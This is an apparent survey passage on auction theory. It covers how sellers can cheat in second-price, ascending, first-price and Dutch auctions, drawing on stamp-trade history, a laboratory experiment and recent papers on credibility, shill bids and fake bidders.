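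Suppose q is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and every seller starts out using the second-price auction. Bidders expect cheating a quarter of the time and bid 80% of their values. A seller who never cheats earns 0.27 and would earn 0.33 by switching to the first-price auction, while one who cheats half the time earns 0.40. Sellers with q below 0.25 therefore switch. Bidders now expect the remaining sellers to cheat 37.5% of the time, so they bid less, and more sellers leave. This continues until only the sellers most likely to cheat are left.

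The argument breaks down if a seller can prove their honesty. Porter and Shoham suggest paying a trusted third party to oversee the auction, and their formula gives the most this would be worth. With two bidders and a P of 0.5, an honest seller would pay up to 1/9, which is a third of the revenue from an honest sale. With ten bidders, the limit would be about 5% of revenue. But running a first-price auction instead costs nothing in this model.

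### Can reputation keep a seller honest?

In Rothkopf and Harstad's second model, a seller holds a series of second-price auctions and decides in each one whether to cheat. Bidders trust the seller until they discover cheating, and from then on they assume the seller always cheats. Rothkopf and Harstad conclude that a trusted seller who cheats whenever it is profitable will eventually destroy this trust.

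Detecting overcharging can take a long time. If each overcharge has a 2% chance of coming to light, the seller has a 13% chance of making a hundred of them without being caught. The temptation to overcharge also varies from sale to sale with the gap between the top two bids, so a seller who charges the correct price when the gap is $5 may not do so when it is $5,000.

Reputation is an even weaker safeguard in the uniform example than it first appears. An honest seller whom two bidders trust earns 1/3 on average. After losing that trust, the seller receives bids of only half of each bidder's value but charges the winner's full bid, and so still earns 1/3 on average. The seller loses only the chance to exploit the bidders' trust again. A bad reputation can deter cheating only if it harms the seller in some other way, most obviously by driving bidders away.

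Deltas (1999), in *When does cheating on mail-in bids pay?*, considers an ascending auction without a reserve price in which one bidder can't attend and leaves a maximum bid with the auctioneer. The auctioneer is supposed to bid for the absentee only as high as necessary to outbid the others, but can push up the price with phantom bids or large bidding increments. Deltas finds that at least some cheating raises revenue, even if everyone expects it, when the absentee's value is more likely to be the highest than the second-highest.

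For example, suppose the absentee's value is uniform between 0 and 2, and a single bidder in the room has a value uniform between 0 and 1. An honest auction sells at the lower value, which averages 0.42. If the auctioneer instead always charges the absentee's full limit, and the absentee expects this, the absentee's best response is to leave a limit of half their value. Whoever wins pays that limit, so revenue averages 0.50, which is 20% more than in the honest auction. However, a quarter of the time the item goes to the person who values it less.

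This works because it makes the bidder who probably has the higher value pay more. If both values are instead uniform between 0 and 1, the same policy lowers revenue from 1/3 to 1/4. The absentee is then like a first-price bidder whose bid always leaks. In that case the auctioneer would gain from promising honesty if absentees believed the promise, but an auctioneer dealing with a particularly keen absentee would not. Deltas therefore concludes that the prospect of a good reputation is not enough to make auctioneers honest.

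### Mail bids in the stamp trade

Stamp dealers used second-price auctions for decades before economists studied them, so their trade is a useful test of these arguments. The earliest one Lucking-Reiley could identify was held by Wainwright & Lewis of Northampton, Massachusetts, in 1893. In 1897, the New York dealer William P. Brown explained the rule in a catalog, using an example in which the two highest bids were $10 and $2. The $10 bidder would pay $2.10, one bid increment above the second-highest bid, but a dishonest dealer could have charged the full $10.

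Dealers called these auctions "mail sales" because they accepted only bids sent or handed in beforehand. Since the 1930s, most mail sales of stamps have used the second-price rule. Herbert Trenchard, a collector with a library of nearly 100,000 stamp catalogs, estimates that at least several hundred companies had run such sales before Vickrey's article appeared in 1961.

Collectors did worry about cheating. Trenchard told Lucking-Reiley that he sent mail bids only to companies he had confidence in, and that he bid more conservatively in mail sales. The first habit deprives distrusted companies of business, which must happen for reputation to deter cheating. The second is the response that Porter and Shoham's model predicts. The model leaves out another of Trenchard's worries, that a surprisingly high bid might prompt the auctioneer to look more closely at the stamp, discover what Trenchard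 had noticed and withdraw it from the sale.

Jeff Purser, the Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, had started out determined not to copy the practices he had seen elsewhere. When he overcharged the customer, he had a bank loan due the next day. His wife, rather than the customer, caught the overcharge. She ran the business with him and agreed to send the invoice only if their next catalog promised the second-price rule "unless we need the money." Purser then recalculated all the invoices according to the rules and decided to stop running auctions.

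The temptation depends partly on how the auctioneer earns money. Lucking-Reiley puts a traditional auctioneer's total fees at around 25% of the price, so an extra $100 on a consigned stamp earns the auctioneer about $25. An auctioneer who owns the stamp keeps the full $100. Absent bidders could avoid the problem by hiring an agent to attend an ascending auction, usually for 1% to 5% of the price. The agent earns slightly more if the price is higher, but has more to lose from a reputation for dishonesty.

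Lucking-Reiley hoped that the internet would reduce the fear of cheating. He once left a maximum bid of $800 on eBay for some used software and won it for $550. Online auction sites at the time typically took 5% or less of the sale price, so they had little to gain from inflating it, and eBay published the losing bids. These safeguards apply only to the site. The seller keeps most of any increase in price and can bid under another name.

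The stamp trade's history shows that the format can last in a market where buyers know about the risk. We can't tell from it how common cheating was, because it consists largely of catalogs and the recollections of a few insiders.

### Why Vickrey auctions are rare

Sealed second-price auctions have remained uncommon outside the stamp trade. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn proposed two explanations in a 1990 article, which Lucking-Reiley summarizes. Bidders may fear that the auctioneer will cheat, or they may not want to reveal their true values to third parties they will deal with later.

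Suppose a company bids $10 million for a drilling lease and gets it for $6 million. If the bids become public, its drilling contractors and the landowner next door learn that the company expects to gain $4 million, and can demand more in later negotiations. A first-price bid reveals less, because everyone bids less than the lease is worth to them.

The two fears have the same effect on bidding. Suppose third parties capture a fraction c of the difference between the winner's bid and the price. A risk-neutral bidder considers losing half of that difference for certain as bad as a 50% chance of losing all of it. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, each therefore bids v/(1 + c), which is Porter and Shoham's formula with c in place of P. When bidders lower their bids because they fear a cheating seller, the sellers who cheat recover the lost revenue, so sellers as a group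 lose nothing. But no seller recovers the money that goes to contractors or neighbors, so even an auctioneer whom everyone trusts would have a reason to avoid the second-price auction.

Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn emphasize disclosure more than cheating, and the stamp trade fits that ranking. Stamp collectors have no workers or contractors who could claim a share of the bargain, but they are as exposed to a dishonest auctioneer as any other bidder. Second-price auctions survived in the stamp trade anyway, which suggests that fear of cheating alone isn't enough to rule out the format. That fear is probably a bigger obstacle where sales are large and infrequent, since a seller who may never meet the same bidders again has little reason to protect a reputation.

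Another likely reason is that close substitutes, such as the ascending auction, avoid some of these problems. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* points out that the second-price idea has spread mainly through hybrids such as eBay's automatic bidding.

Publishing the losing bids helps the winner check the price but exposes the losers' values. Hiding those bids even from the seller can allow the undetectable overcharges that *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* describes.

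### Overcharging in the laboratory

*Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2023) measured how often sellers overcharge when they can do so safely, which neither theory nor the stamp trade reveals. The experiment had 285 participants at the University of East Anglia. In each round, two buyers with values drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 bid for an item, and a third participant, the seller, received the revenue. Participants kept their roles for ten rounds, but the groups changed every round and were anonymous, so sellers could not build a reputation.

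Each participant played in one of three auction formats. Two were ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, where the seller made no decisions. In the third, the instructions described the second-price rule, but the seller saw both bids, chose the winner and could set any price up to the winner's bid. Buyers knew this, and the losing buyer never saw the price. If sellers care only about money, they should always charge the winner's full bid, and buyers should bid half their values, as in a first-price auction.

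Sellers chose the higher bidder in 476 of 480 auctions and overcharged in about 82% of those where the two bids differed. On average, they took 60% of the gap between the bids. Of the 48 sellers, three never overcharged, 22 sometimes did and 23 did every time, but only six took the whole gap in every round. Sellers were about four percentage points more likely to overcharge for every additional ten tokens between the bids.

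In a separate task, these sellers saw a number from 1 to 10 and were paid 50p for each point they reported. Of the 48 sellers, 43 reported the number truthfully. In the auction, these 43 took a share of the gap that was 33 percentage points smaller than the other five's, but many of them still overcharged.

The table shows how buyers responded. The bids are estimates of the average share of value that buyers bid.

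| | Predicted bid | Actual bid | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First-price** | 50% of value | 74% | 50 |
| **Second-price, seller sets the price** | 50% | 83% | 53 |
| **Second-price, honest** | 100% | 101% | 36 |

Buyers reduced their bids when the seller could cheat, but not by enough to protect themselves. A risk-neutral buyer facing a seller who takes 60% of the gap should bid v/1.6, or about 63% of value. Bidding 83% would make sense if sellers took only about a fifth of the gap. The overbidding may not reflect misplaced trust, because buyers in the first-price auction also bid far more than predicted.

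As a result, sellers who could set the price earned more by cheating, averaging 53 tokens compared with 36 in the honest second-price auction. They also earned slightly more than in the first-price auction, but that difference was not statistically significant in the last five rounds. A seller who followed the rules while buyers suspected cheating would have earned less than in the honest auction, because bids were about 18% lower. That drop is roughly half of what Porter and Shoham's formula predicts when sellers take 60% of the gap.

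Dianat and Freer suspected that sellers held back because they disliked breaking rules. To test this, they ran the same auction with another 72 participants without mentioning the second-price rule. The instructions said only that the seller would choose the winner and a price no higher than that buyer's bid. Sellers took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and buyers bid 75% of their values, almost the same as in the first-price auction. Sellers who merely wanted to be kind to buyers would have had no reason to charge more under the new instructions, so sellers seem to have held back earlier because of the stated rule.

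That restraint may be weaker in a business that depends on the revenue, as Purser's case suggests. But real buyers can refuse to deal with a seller they distrust, which participants in the experiment could not do. Dianat and Freer recommend that sellers publish the two highest bids. The real runner-up could then detect an invented second bid by checking the figures, but a shill bid entered under a false name could still go undetected. Publishing the bids would also reveal the winner's valuation.

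## Choosing a format whose rules the seller has no reason to break

A seller who would rather not publish the bids can choose a format in which cheating isn't profitable, so bidders have less need to check the price.

### What a seller can get away with

Akbarpour and Li imagine a seller who runs the auction by telephone. The seller announces the rules and then calls the bidders privately, one at a time. In each call, the seller tells the bidder what the rules require at that point, such as the current price, and the bidder chooses one of the permitted replies. The calls continue until the seller decides who gets the item and what each bidder pays.

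Bidders know only what they heard and said in their own calls, whether they won and what they paid. What a bidder sees has an innocent explanation if an honest auction could have produced it for some set of values held by the other bidders. In a second-price auction, charging 0.79 to someone who bid 0.80 has an innocent explanation, but charging them 0.85 does not, because the winner never pays more than their own bid.

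A breach of the rules is a safe deviation if what each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. These explanations can contradict one another because the bidders don't share what they saw. For example, the winner can believe the runner-up bid 0.79 while the runner-up knows the bid was 0.60. An auction is credible if no safe deviation raises the seller's expected profit. The second-price auction is not credible.

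The seller can also lie during the auction. In an ascending auction, for example, they can tell the last remaining bidder that somebody else is still bidding. Akbarpour and Li note that Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out such fake bids, known as chandelier bids.

Fully private communication is a simplifying assumption, but many auctions come close to it. Mobile operators don't want competitors to know how much they value a band of spectrum. In recent spectrum auctions in Ireland, the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland, the auctioneer kept the losing bids secret even after the sale. To prevent collusion, procurement rules often forbid bidders to confer.

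If all bidders announced their bids publicly and simultaneously, the seller would have nothing to lie about. Akbarpour and Li show that a second-price auction is still not credible if only some of the bidders share what they know afterward. As long as one bidder stays silent, the seller can attribute an invented bid to that bidder.

### The trilemma

Akbarpour and Li's main result is that an optimal auction can have any two of three properties, but not all three: being static, strategy-proof and credible. For each pair of properties, only one optimal format has both. An auction is static if each bidder acts only once, without knowing what the others have done, as in any sealed-bid auction.

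| Properties | The only optimal auction with both |
|---|---|
| **Static and strategy-proof** | Second-price |
| **Static and credible** | First-price |
| **Strategy-proof and credible** | Ascending |

The result rests on several assumptions. Bidders draw their private values independently from the same distribution, and the distribution is regular, which means that the virtual value rises with v. Only the winner pays. The seller knows the distribution and can therefore set the optimal reserve price. The item is worth nothing to the seller, and everyone knows this. (A seller with a private cost has further ways to cheat.)

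A credible sealed-bid auction must be first-price. If a bidder who bid 0.40 sometimes paid 0.30 and sometimes 0.35, depending on the other bids, the seller could charge 0.35 every time, and the bidder would assume that the other bids required it. The winner's payment can therefore depend only on their own bid. An optimal auction also sells to the bidder with the highest value, if that value is above the reserve, and that bidder is the one who has offered the most.

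By contrast, a seller in a first-price auction can't gain by cheating. The only amount they can charge a bidder without arousing suspicion is that bidder's own bid, and the rules already give the seller the highest bid. William Vickrey noticed this in 1961 and called the first-price auction "automatically self-policing".

In a strategy-proof auction, the price the winner pays has to come from the other bidders' bids. If changing a winning bid changed the price, bidders would have a reason to shade their bids. In a sealed-bid auction, the seller sees the others' bids and can misreport them.

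Akbarpour and Li extend the argument to auctions with several rounds. In any credible auction, a bidder who might win without hearing from the seller again must already know the price they would pay. The Dutch auction meets this condition because whoever stops the clock pays the price it shows. It is credible but neither static nor strategy-proof.

### Why a fake bid doesn't pay in an ascending auction

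In an ascending auction, the winner's payment depends on the other bidders' values, but the auction can still be credible because the seller never learns how high the winner would have gone.

Take two bidders with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a reserve of 1/2, which is optimal. One bidder quits at 0.6. The seller should now sell to the other at 0.6, but could pretend that the first bidder is still in and ask for 0.7. All the seller knows is that the remaining bidder's value lies somewhere between 0.6 and 1. The chance that it is at least 0.7 is 0.3/0.4, or three in four, so asking for 0.7 brings in

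0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525

on average, which is less than 0.6. If the remaining bidder quits too, the seller keeps the item, because an honest ascending auction never sells to someone who has quit. A smaller lie doesn't help either. Asking for 0.61 succeeds 97.5% of the time and brings in 0.595.

If the remaining bidder's value is 0.8, that bidder would have paid 0.7 if asked. In a second-price auction, the seller would have known this from the sealed bid.

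More generally, raising the price from p to q with a fake bid brings in

q(1 − q) / (1 − p)

on average. The numerator is largest at q = 1/2, so once the price has reached 1/2, any further increase loses money. Below 1/2, the seller does gain from a fake bid. Suppose there is no reserve and one bidder is left at a price of 0.3. Asking for 0.5 succeeds with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, and brings in 0.357 on average instead of 0.3. With the optimal reserve in place, the price is never low enough for this to pay.

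Akbarpour and Li's general proof uses the same link with the reserve. In an ascending auction, a bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches their value, whatever safe deviation the seller is carrying out. If some safe deviation earned the seller more, the seller could announce it openly as the new rules, and bidders would still join and bid as before. The new auction would then earn more than the optimal auction, which is impossible.

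The proof also shows that the result depends on the reserve. A public body that sets no reserve, so that the item goes to whoever values it most, can't rely on this result to keep its auctioneer honest. Neither can a seller who misjudges the distribution of bidders' values and sets the reserve too low. If those values are correlated, the price at which one bidder quits gives information about the others' values, so the best reserve may change during the sale. Akbarpour and Li find that a modified ascending auction is still credible for one common form of correlation.

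The ascending auction is the only credible strategy-proof format because of how little it asks. Everyone who could still win gives the same answer at each price, which is that they are still in. In any other strategy-proof optimal auction, the seller at some point asks a question that separates bidders who could still win according to their values. Akbarpour and Li show how the seller can turn the answer into a higher price, sometimes by misreporting one bidder's replies to another halfway through the sale. (Their proof uses values that rise in steps and a fixed order for breaking ties. It also assumes that a seller who is in a position to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer does so in a single question.)

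The price of having both properties is speed. Some online advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds, which leaves no time for several rounds.

### Unequal bidders and losers who pay

An ordinary ascending auction is not credible when the seller knows that one bidder is likely to value the item more than another. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's is uniform between 0 and 2. If the weaker bidder quits at 0.7, the stronger bidder's value lies between 0.7 and 2. A fake bid that raises the price to 1 succeeds with probability 1/1.3, or 77%, and brings in 0.77 on average instead of 0.70.

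Akbarpour and Li propose comparing virtual values instead of bids. For a bidder with value v, the virtual value is 2v − 1 if the bidder is the weaker one and 2v − 2 if the bidder is the stronger one, so the stronger bidder must offer 0.5 more to stay level. The reserve is 1 for the stronger bidder and 0.5 for the weaker. If the stronger bidder's value is 1.2 and the weaker bidder's is 0.8, the stronger bidder quits when their price passes 1.2, and the weaker bidder wins at 0.7.

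The seller has turned away someone who was willing to pay 1.2. The seller could have offered both bidders the same price without either noticing. But this auction is optimal when selling to these two bidders, and truthful bidding is still best against any safe deviation, so the earlier proof applies and cheating doesn't raise the seller's revenue on average. One drawback is that the item can go to the bidder who values it less. A strong bidder also has a reason to hide behind a proxy, and a seller who can't tell the bidders apart is back in the symmetric case.

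The trilemma also assumes that losers pay nothing. Without that assumption, the credible sealed-bid auctions form a larger group, which Akbarpour and Li call twin-bid auctions. Each bid consists of two amounts, one that the bidder pays if they win and one if they lose. The bidder whose first amount exceeds the second by the most wins the item. First-price auctions with an entry fee work this way, and so do all-pay auctions, in which everyone pays their bid.

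In an all-pay auction with two bidders whose values v are drawn uniformly from [0, 1], each bids v²/2. The seller collects both bids whoever wins, and so gains nothing by lying about the result. But if handing over the item costs the seller anything, the seller would rather keep it and let each bidder assume that the other had won. Twin-bid auctions are strategy-proof only in degenerate cases, so letting losers pay does not avoid the trilemma.

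### What happens when the seller may not learn the losing values

An ascending auction hides how high the winner would have gone, but the seller learns where each loser quit. Losers may want to keep that private, since they may face the same seller in a later auction or negotiation. To set a second-price payment, the seller only needs to know who values the item most and what the second-highest value is. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* examines whether the lower values can stay hidden.

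Suppose three bidders have whole-number values of 100, 10 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The seller could start at 100 and work down, asking each bidder whether their value is at least the current number. The first bidder says yes at 100 and the second says yes at 10. The seller stops there and charges the winner 10, having learned only that the third bidder's value is 10 or less. But the seller learned that the winner's value was 100 before learning the correct price, so they can charge 100 instead, and the winner will assume that a rival's value was also 100.

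Working up from the bottom avoids this problem but exposes the third bidder, who says yes at 1 and no at 2.

The paper's definition of protection requires the seller's complete record of questions and answers to stay the same when any loser's value changes from one amount below the price to another. Its credibility requirement is weaker than Akbarpour and Li's. It rules out only those safe deviations that raise revenue for some combination of values and never lower it for any other.

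The theorem states that with at least three bidders and at least three possible values, no second-price sale with private questions and no randomness meets both requirements. The proof starts with the first question whose answer gives the seller any information. Suppose the seller asks one bidder this question, and two others have the highest possible value, 100. The price will then be 100, and the first bidder will lose with any value below that. The protection requires the bidder to give the same answer for all of those losing values, so the question can only reveal whether the bidder's value is 100.

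A seller who hears that a bidder's value is 100 can work out how that bidder would truthfully answer every later question. The seller can question the others first and find out who should win. If it is this bidder, the seller picks the highest price they could have paid in an honest auction, asks them the questions they would have heard in that auction, and charges that price. The other bidders notice nothing, and revenue never falls.

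A bidder with exactly the highest possible value may be rare, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the seller gains much. But in the top-down procedure, the seller can overcharge almost any winner. With n bidders and uniform values between 0 and 100, the average overcharge approaches 100/(n + 1) as the steps between possible values shrink. That is 25 with three bidders, on top of an honest price that averages 50, and about 9 with ten bidders.

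Protecting only some of the bidders doesn't help much. With whole-number values, a credible procedure can guarantee the protection to at most two bidders, however many take part. The bottom-up procedure can be credible in this weaker sense, but only if the seller has to sell to someone. A seller who may keep the item can cheat when two of three bidders have turned down a price of 1. Because there is no reserve price, the honest price is then zero, so the seller loses nothing by asking the third bidder for 1.

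The result adds a drawback to choosing strategy-proofness and credibility from the trilemma, because a second-price sale with both properties lets the seller learn losing values that the price doesn't depend on. A buyer of services therefore can't offer suppliers a second-price rule that it has no reason to break and also promise never to see how far they were from winning. A Dutch auction avoids this problem because it is credible and keeps the losing bids hidden, but it isn't strategy-proof.

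Another solution is for the seller to make one announcement to all bidders that states the price and names the bidder who set it. The seller can't inflate this price without the named bidder noticing, because that bidder would know they hadn't agreed to it. The announcement keeps the lower values hidden but reveals the runner-up's value to everyone.

### Shill bids in an honestly run auction

The seller in these models can lie about real bidders but can't add fake ones. In *Shill-Proof Auctions*, Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024) study the opposite case, where everyone sees the real bids correctly but some bidders may secretly be working for the seller. They cite an estimate that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors are shills.

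With private values, a shill bid and a reserve price both stop the item from selling below a certain amount. The important difference is that the seller sets a reserve before seeing any bids but can base a shill bid on the bidding so far.

Komo and colleagues define two standards. An auction is weakly shill-proof if a seller who sees each bid as it comes in, but doesn't know the bidders' values, can't expect to gain from shill bids. It is strongly shill-proof if even a seller who knew every value couldn't gain from them. An ascending auction with the optimal reserve meets only the weaker standard. At a price of 0.6, a seller who doesn't know the remaining bidder's value has no reason to bid 0.7, but one who knows it is 0.8 would push the price to 0.79.

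In a Dutch auction, any bid ends the sale. If a shill bids, the seller keeps the item and receives no money, regardless of what the seller knows about the bidders. Komo and colleagues prove that the Dutch auction with the optimal reserve is the only strongly shill-proof optimal auction among those in which everyone sees every action.

The first step of the proof is that the winner must pay their own bid. Otherwise, in a sale with only one real bidder, the shills would choose the bids that made that person pay most. The second step rules out pay-your-bid formats other than the Dutch auction, because in any other public auction somebody can show interest without ending the sale. A shill who does so in effect raises the reserve or makes the competition look stronger, which brings in more money for some combinations of values.

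For example, suppose bidders in a first-price auction announce their bids one after another. The last bidder, whose value is 0.8, needs only to beat the highest bid so far. A seller who knows this can enter a shill bid of 0.79 just beforehand. This doesn't work in a sealed first-price auction, because bidders don't see the shill bid before making their own. The theorem doesn't cover sealed auctions, since it concerns public ones.

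The Dutch auction also suits sellers who don't want a reserve or don't know where to set it. Without a reserve, an ascending auction gives the seller a reason to place shill bids up to the price at which the reserve should have been, while a Dutch auction whose price can fall to zero does not. Komo and colleagues describe a hybrid that starts at the optimal reserve and raises the price if anyone bids, or lowers it until someone accepts if nobody does. Fish auctions in Honolulu and Sydney and flower auctions in Istanbul work roughly like this. Among public auctions that always sell to the highest-value bidder, any format that isn't Dutch in its lower price range gives the seller a reason to use shills under some regular distribution of bidders' values.

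For optimal auctions, Komo and colleagues show that strong shill-proofness implies credibility and that credibility implies weak shill-proofness. One format that is weakly shill-proof but not credible starts as an ascending auction and, at a set price, switches to sealed second-price bidding among the remaining bidders. A shill who wants to influence the sealed stage must stay in until the switch and risks being the last bidder left. If the switching price is high enough, that risk outweighs the gain, and for some distributions of bidders' values the auction needs only a small fraction of the usual rounds. This format suits a seller who uses an honest auctioneer, because a seller who runs the sale can read the sealed bids and invent a runner-up.

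### Fake bidders and the number of rivals

In a first-price auction, people bid more when they think they have more rivals, so a shill may raise the price just by appearing on the list of bidders, without making a serious bid. Zeng (2026), in *Identity-Compatible Auctions*, studies this by letting the number of real buyers vary, so that an additional bidder doesn't look suspicious. An auction is identity-compatible for the seller if the seller can't gain by adding fake bidders, and for the buyers if no buyer can gain by posing as several people.

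Suppose two real buyers, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, take part in a first-price auction without a reserve. Each bids half their value if they know there are only two bidders, but two-thirds of it if the seller registers a fake bidder and announces three. A buyer with a value of 0.8 then offers 0.53 instead of 0.40, and average revenue rises from 0.33 to 0.44, even though the fake bidder never bids.

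The remedy is to hide the number of bidders. Zeng calls an auction that does this dark and one that reveals the number lit. In a dark auction, a buyer with a value of 0.8 who thinks that one rival and two rivals are equally likely bids 0.46, however many fake names the seller adds.

Zeng proves that the dark first-price auction with the optimal reserve is essentially the only optimal dark auction that meets three conditions. The seller can't gain from fake bidders, even if the seller knows every buyer's value, no buyer can expect to gain from posing as several, and no buyer ever ends up worse off than if they had stayed away. Fake bids can't change the price directly because the winner pays their own bid, and they can't change how much real buyers bid because the number of bidders is hidden.

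No optimal lit auction meets the first condition together with either of the other two. In an all-pay auction, the seller loses on average by adding fake bidders, but a low-value buyer can gain by adding one. When a third bidder is announced, buyers with low values bid less, because they expect to lose and would have to pay anyway. With uniform values, a buyer with a value of 0.4 bids 0.08 against one rival but only 0.043 against two.

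Bidders can also use fake identities to take up places in a final round. Zeng describes a procurement auction in which the two suppliers with the lowest sealed bids reach a final, where the price falls from the lower bid. A supplier who expects to have the lowest bid can submit it twice under different names. If it is the lowest, both names reach the final, where one withdraws immediately and the other wins without cutting its price. Zeng cites evidence, including a cartel case confirmed in court, that colluding suppliers in Slovak public procurement have used a similar tactic.

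If the number of bidders has to be public, the best a seller can do is post a fixed price. Zeng proves this under slightly stricter conditions, which also prevent the seller from manipulating tie-breaks. Fake bidders can't influence a posted price, but the seller can't benefit when many real buyers turn up. With exactly two uniform buyers, the best posted price is 0.58 and earns 0.385 on average, 8% less than the optimal auction. With ten, the best price is 0.79 and earns 0.715, 13% less than the optimal auction.

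A seller who might prefer an auction that leaves room for fake bidders can get the same outcome from a dark auction in which nobody gains from fake identities. Zeng shows that this holds when buyers expect fake bidders and so take them into account.

### Which standard fits which seller

The standards rank formats differently because they assume the seller has different powers. A credible auction must withstand a seller who runs the sale, reads every message and lies to bidders, but can't add fake bidders. Shill-proofness concerns a seller who places fake bids while the number of apparent bidders stays fixed. Under identity compatibility, the seller can also choose that number, but an honest party runs the sale. The table shows which formats withstand each kind of seller, assuming regular values and an optimal reserve.

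| | Seller runs the sale and lies about bids | Shill sees earlier bids | Seller adds bidders without knowing values | Seller adds bidders and knows values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second-price** | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Ascending** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **First-price, number announced** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **First-price, number hidden** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a second-price auction, a seller who knows nothing about the bids gains nothing from a shill bid, because it only works as a reserve price, and the reserve is already optimal. A collector who consigns a stamp to an honest auction house therefore has no reason to bid on it under a false name. If a friend at the auction house tells the collector what the mail bids are, the last column applies, and neither the second-price nor the ascending auction is safe.

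The first-price auction with a hidden number of bidders withstands all four sellers but, like other sealed first-price auctions, is vulnerable to bids being leaked to a rival. If buyers can't tell how many others are bidding, a Dutch clock gives the same protection against the seller and leaves no sealed bids for a rival to read. Bidders would still have to work out how far below their value to bid, which a strategy-proof auction does not require.

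## When the seller approaches bidders one at a time

The trilemma assumes that everyone knows what the item is worth to the seller, so bidders can work out the optimal reserve and would notice if the seller quoted a different one. In most private sales, bidders can't do this because they don't know the seller's value. They may not know the lowest price a homeowner would accept, or that an online seller has an offer from elsewhere. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, call this value the seller's cost and show that keeping it private creates a new way to cheat. A seller who contacts bidders one at a time, as an agent selling a house by phone might, can use one bidder's answer to set the terms for the next.

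### A false reserve for the second bidder

In the paper's example, two bidders each value the item at 1 or 2, with equal probability. The seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7, and the bidders don't know which. A seller with a cost of 0 should set a reserve of 1 and accept bids of 1 or 5/3. A seller with a cost of 0.7 should set a reserve of 2, which only a bidder with a value of 2 will pay.

A bidder with a value of 2 would offer at most 5/3 instead of bidding 1. A bid of 5/3 beats a rival whose value is 1 and ties with one whose value is 2, so it wins three-quarters of the time and earns 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 on average. A bid of 1 also earns 1/4 on average, because it wins a quarter of the time and earns 1 when it does.

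Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder has offered 5/3. If the seller follows the rules, the sale brings in 5/3 whatever the second bidder does. But the seller can tell the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time the second bidder accepts. The other half they decline, and the seller still has the first offer. The expected payoff is

1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 5/3 = 11/6,

or 1.83 instead of 1.67. The same lie pays if the first offer is only 1, raising the expected payoff from 1.33 to 1.50.

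Neither bidder can detect the lie, because each heard a reserve that an honest seller could have set. The first heard a reserve of 1, which is right for a seller with a cost of 0, and the second heard a reserve of 2, which is right for a seller with a cost of 0.7. The lie is therefore a safe deviation, and the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible.

### Why the seller ends up worse off

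A first bidder who expects the lie has no reason to offer 5/3. The seller will tell the second bidder that the reserve is 2 whatever the first bidder offers, so the first bidder wins only when the second's value is 1, which is half the time. A first bidder with a value of 2 then earns 1/6 on average by offering 5/3 and 1/2 by offering 1, so the first bidder offers 1. The seller receives 2 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 1.5, the same as in an honest auction.

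The seller neither gains nor loses here only because a bidder with a value of 1 has a virtual value of exactly zero. A seller with a cost of 0 therefore earns the same on average whether or not such bidders can win. As Banchio and colleagues note, this seller could set a reserve of 2 for everyone. When values vary more, the seller loses.

If two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the optimal reserve for a seller with cost c is (1 + c)/2, or 0.5 if the cost is 0. A trusting first bidder with a value of 0.8 offers 0.556. A seller who then follows the rules expects to receive 0.563, while one who tells the second bidder that the reserve is 0.75 expects 0.607.

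Now suppose both bidders know the order of the calls and understand what the seller is doing. The seller treats the first offer, b, as a new cost and asks the second bidder for (1 + b)/2. The first bidder wins if the second's value is below that amount, so their expected profit is

(v − b) × (1 + b)/2.

The slope in b is (v − 1 − 2b)/2, which is negative for any positive b because v is at most 1. The first bidder therefore gains nothing by raising the offer, and offers the minimum of 0.5 however much they want the item. The seller then asks the second bidder for 0.75. Average revenue is 0.406, compared with 0.417 in an honest auction. One time in sixteen, the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

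The loss is small in this case, but it can grow if the seller keeps going back for more. McAdams and Schwarz (2007), in *Credible Sales Mechanisms and Intermediaries*, study a seller who cannot credibly close a sale. Buyers who expect more bargaining hold back their best offers, which forces the seller to bargain for longer. The seller avoids this problem if another round of offers is either very expensive, so that everyone believes the first round is final, or almost free. If the cost is between these extremes, there may be several rounds and significant losses.

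Bidders also have reason to be careful in informal talks before a sale. In *Pre-auction strategic communication* (Yan, 2026), bidders privately tell the seller how much they value the item, and the seller makes no promise about how to use what they say. Yan finds that in equilibrium the seller can't run an auction that discriminates between bidders, even after forming different views of them, because no bidder would want to sound keen if it led to worse terms.

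### Sealed bids when the seller's cost is private

False reserves can be profitable beyond this example. Banchio and colleagues consider bidders whose values come from one regular distribution and a seller whose cost can lie anywhere in the same range. They prove that in the optimal first-price auction, the seller can almost always profit by lying to the last bidder. The seller should quote that bidder a higher reserve if an earlier bid exceeds the true reserve, and a slightly lower one otherwise.

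Banchio and colleagues prove that no static auction is both optimal and credible, however it treats the seller's information. Hiding the cost until all the bids are in therefore doesn't solve the problem, even though the last bidder would then have no reserve to be misled about.

They first show that, among static auctions that treat bidders alike and charge only the winner, the only credible ones are first-price auctions in which the permitted bids are public and don't depend on the seller's cost. If the permitted bids depended on the cost, the seller could collect all the bids but one and then offer the last bidder whichever set of permitted bids would bring in more. The cost can matter only after the bidding, when the seller rejects a top bid below it, so it acts as a secret reserve price.

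A secret reserve above the cost wouldn't be credible. With uniform values, a seller whose cost is 0.4 would like to refuse any bid below 0.7. But once a bid of 0.6 has arrived, the seller earns 0.2 by accepting it and nothing by refusing it. The seller therefore sells too often to earn the optimal profit.

Another example illustrates how much this matters. Two bidders have uniform values, and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. The table shows expected profit after subtracting the cost.

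| Auction | Reserve or permitted bids | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| **First-price, one public reserve** | 0.625 and above | 0.246 |
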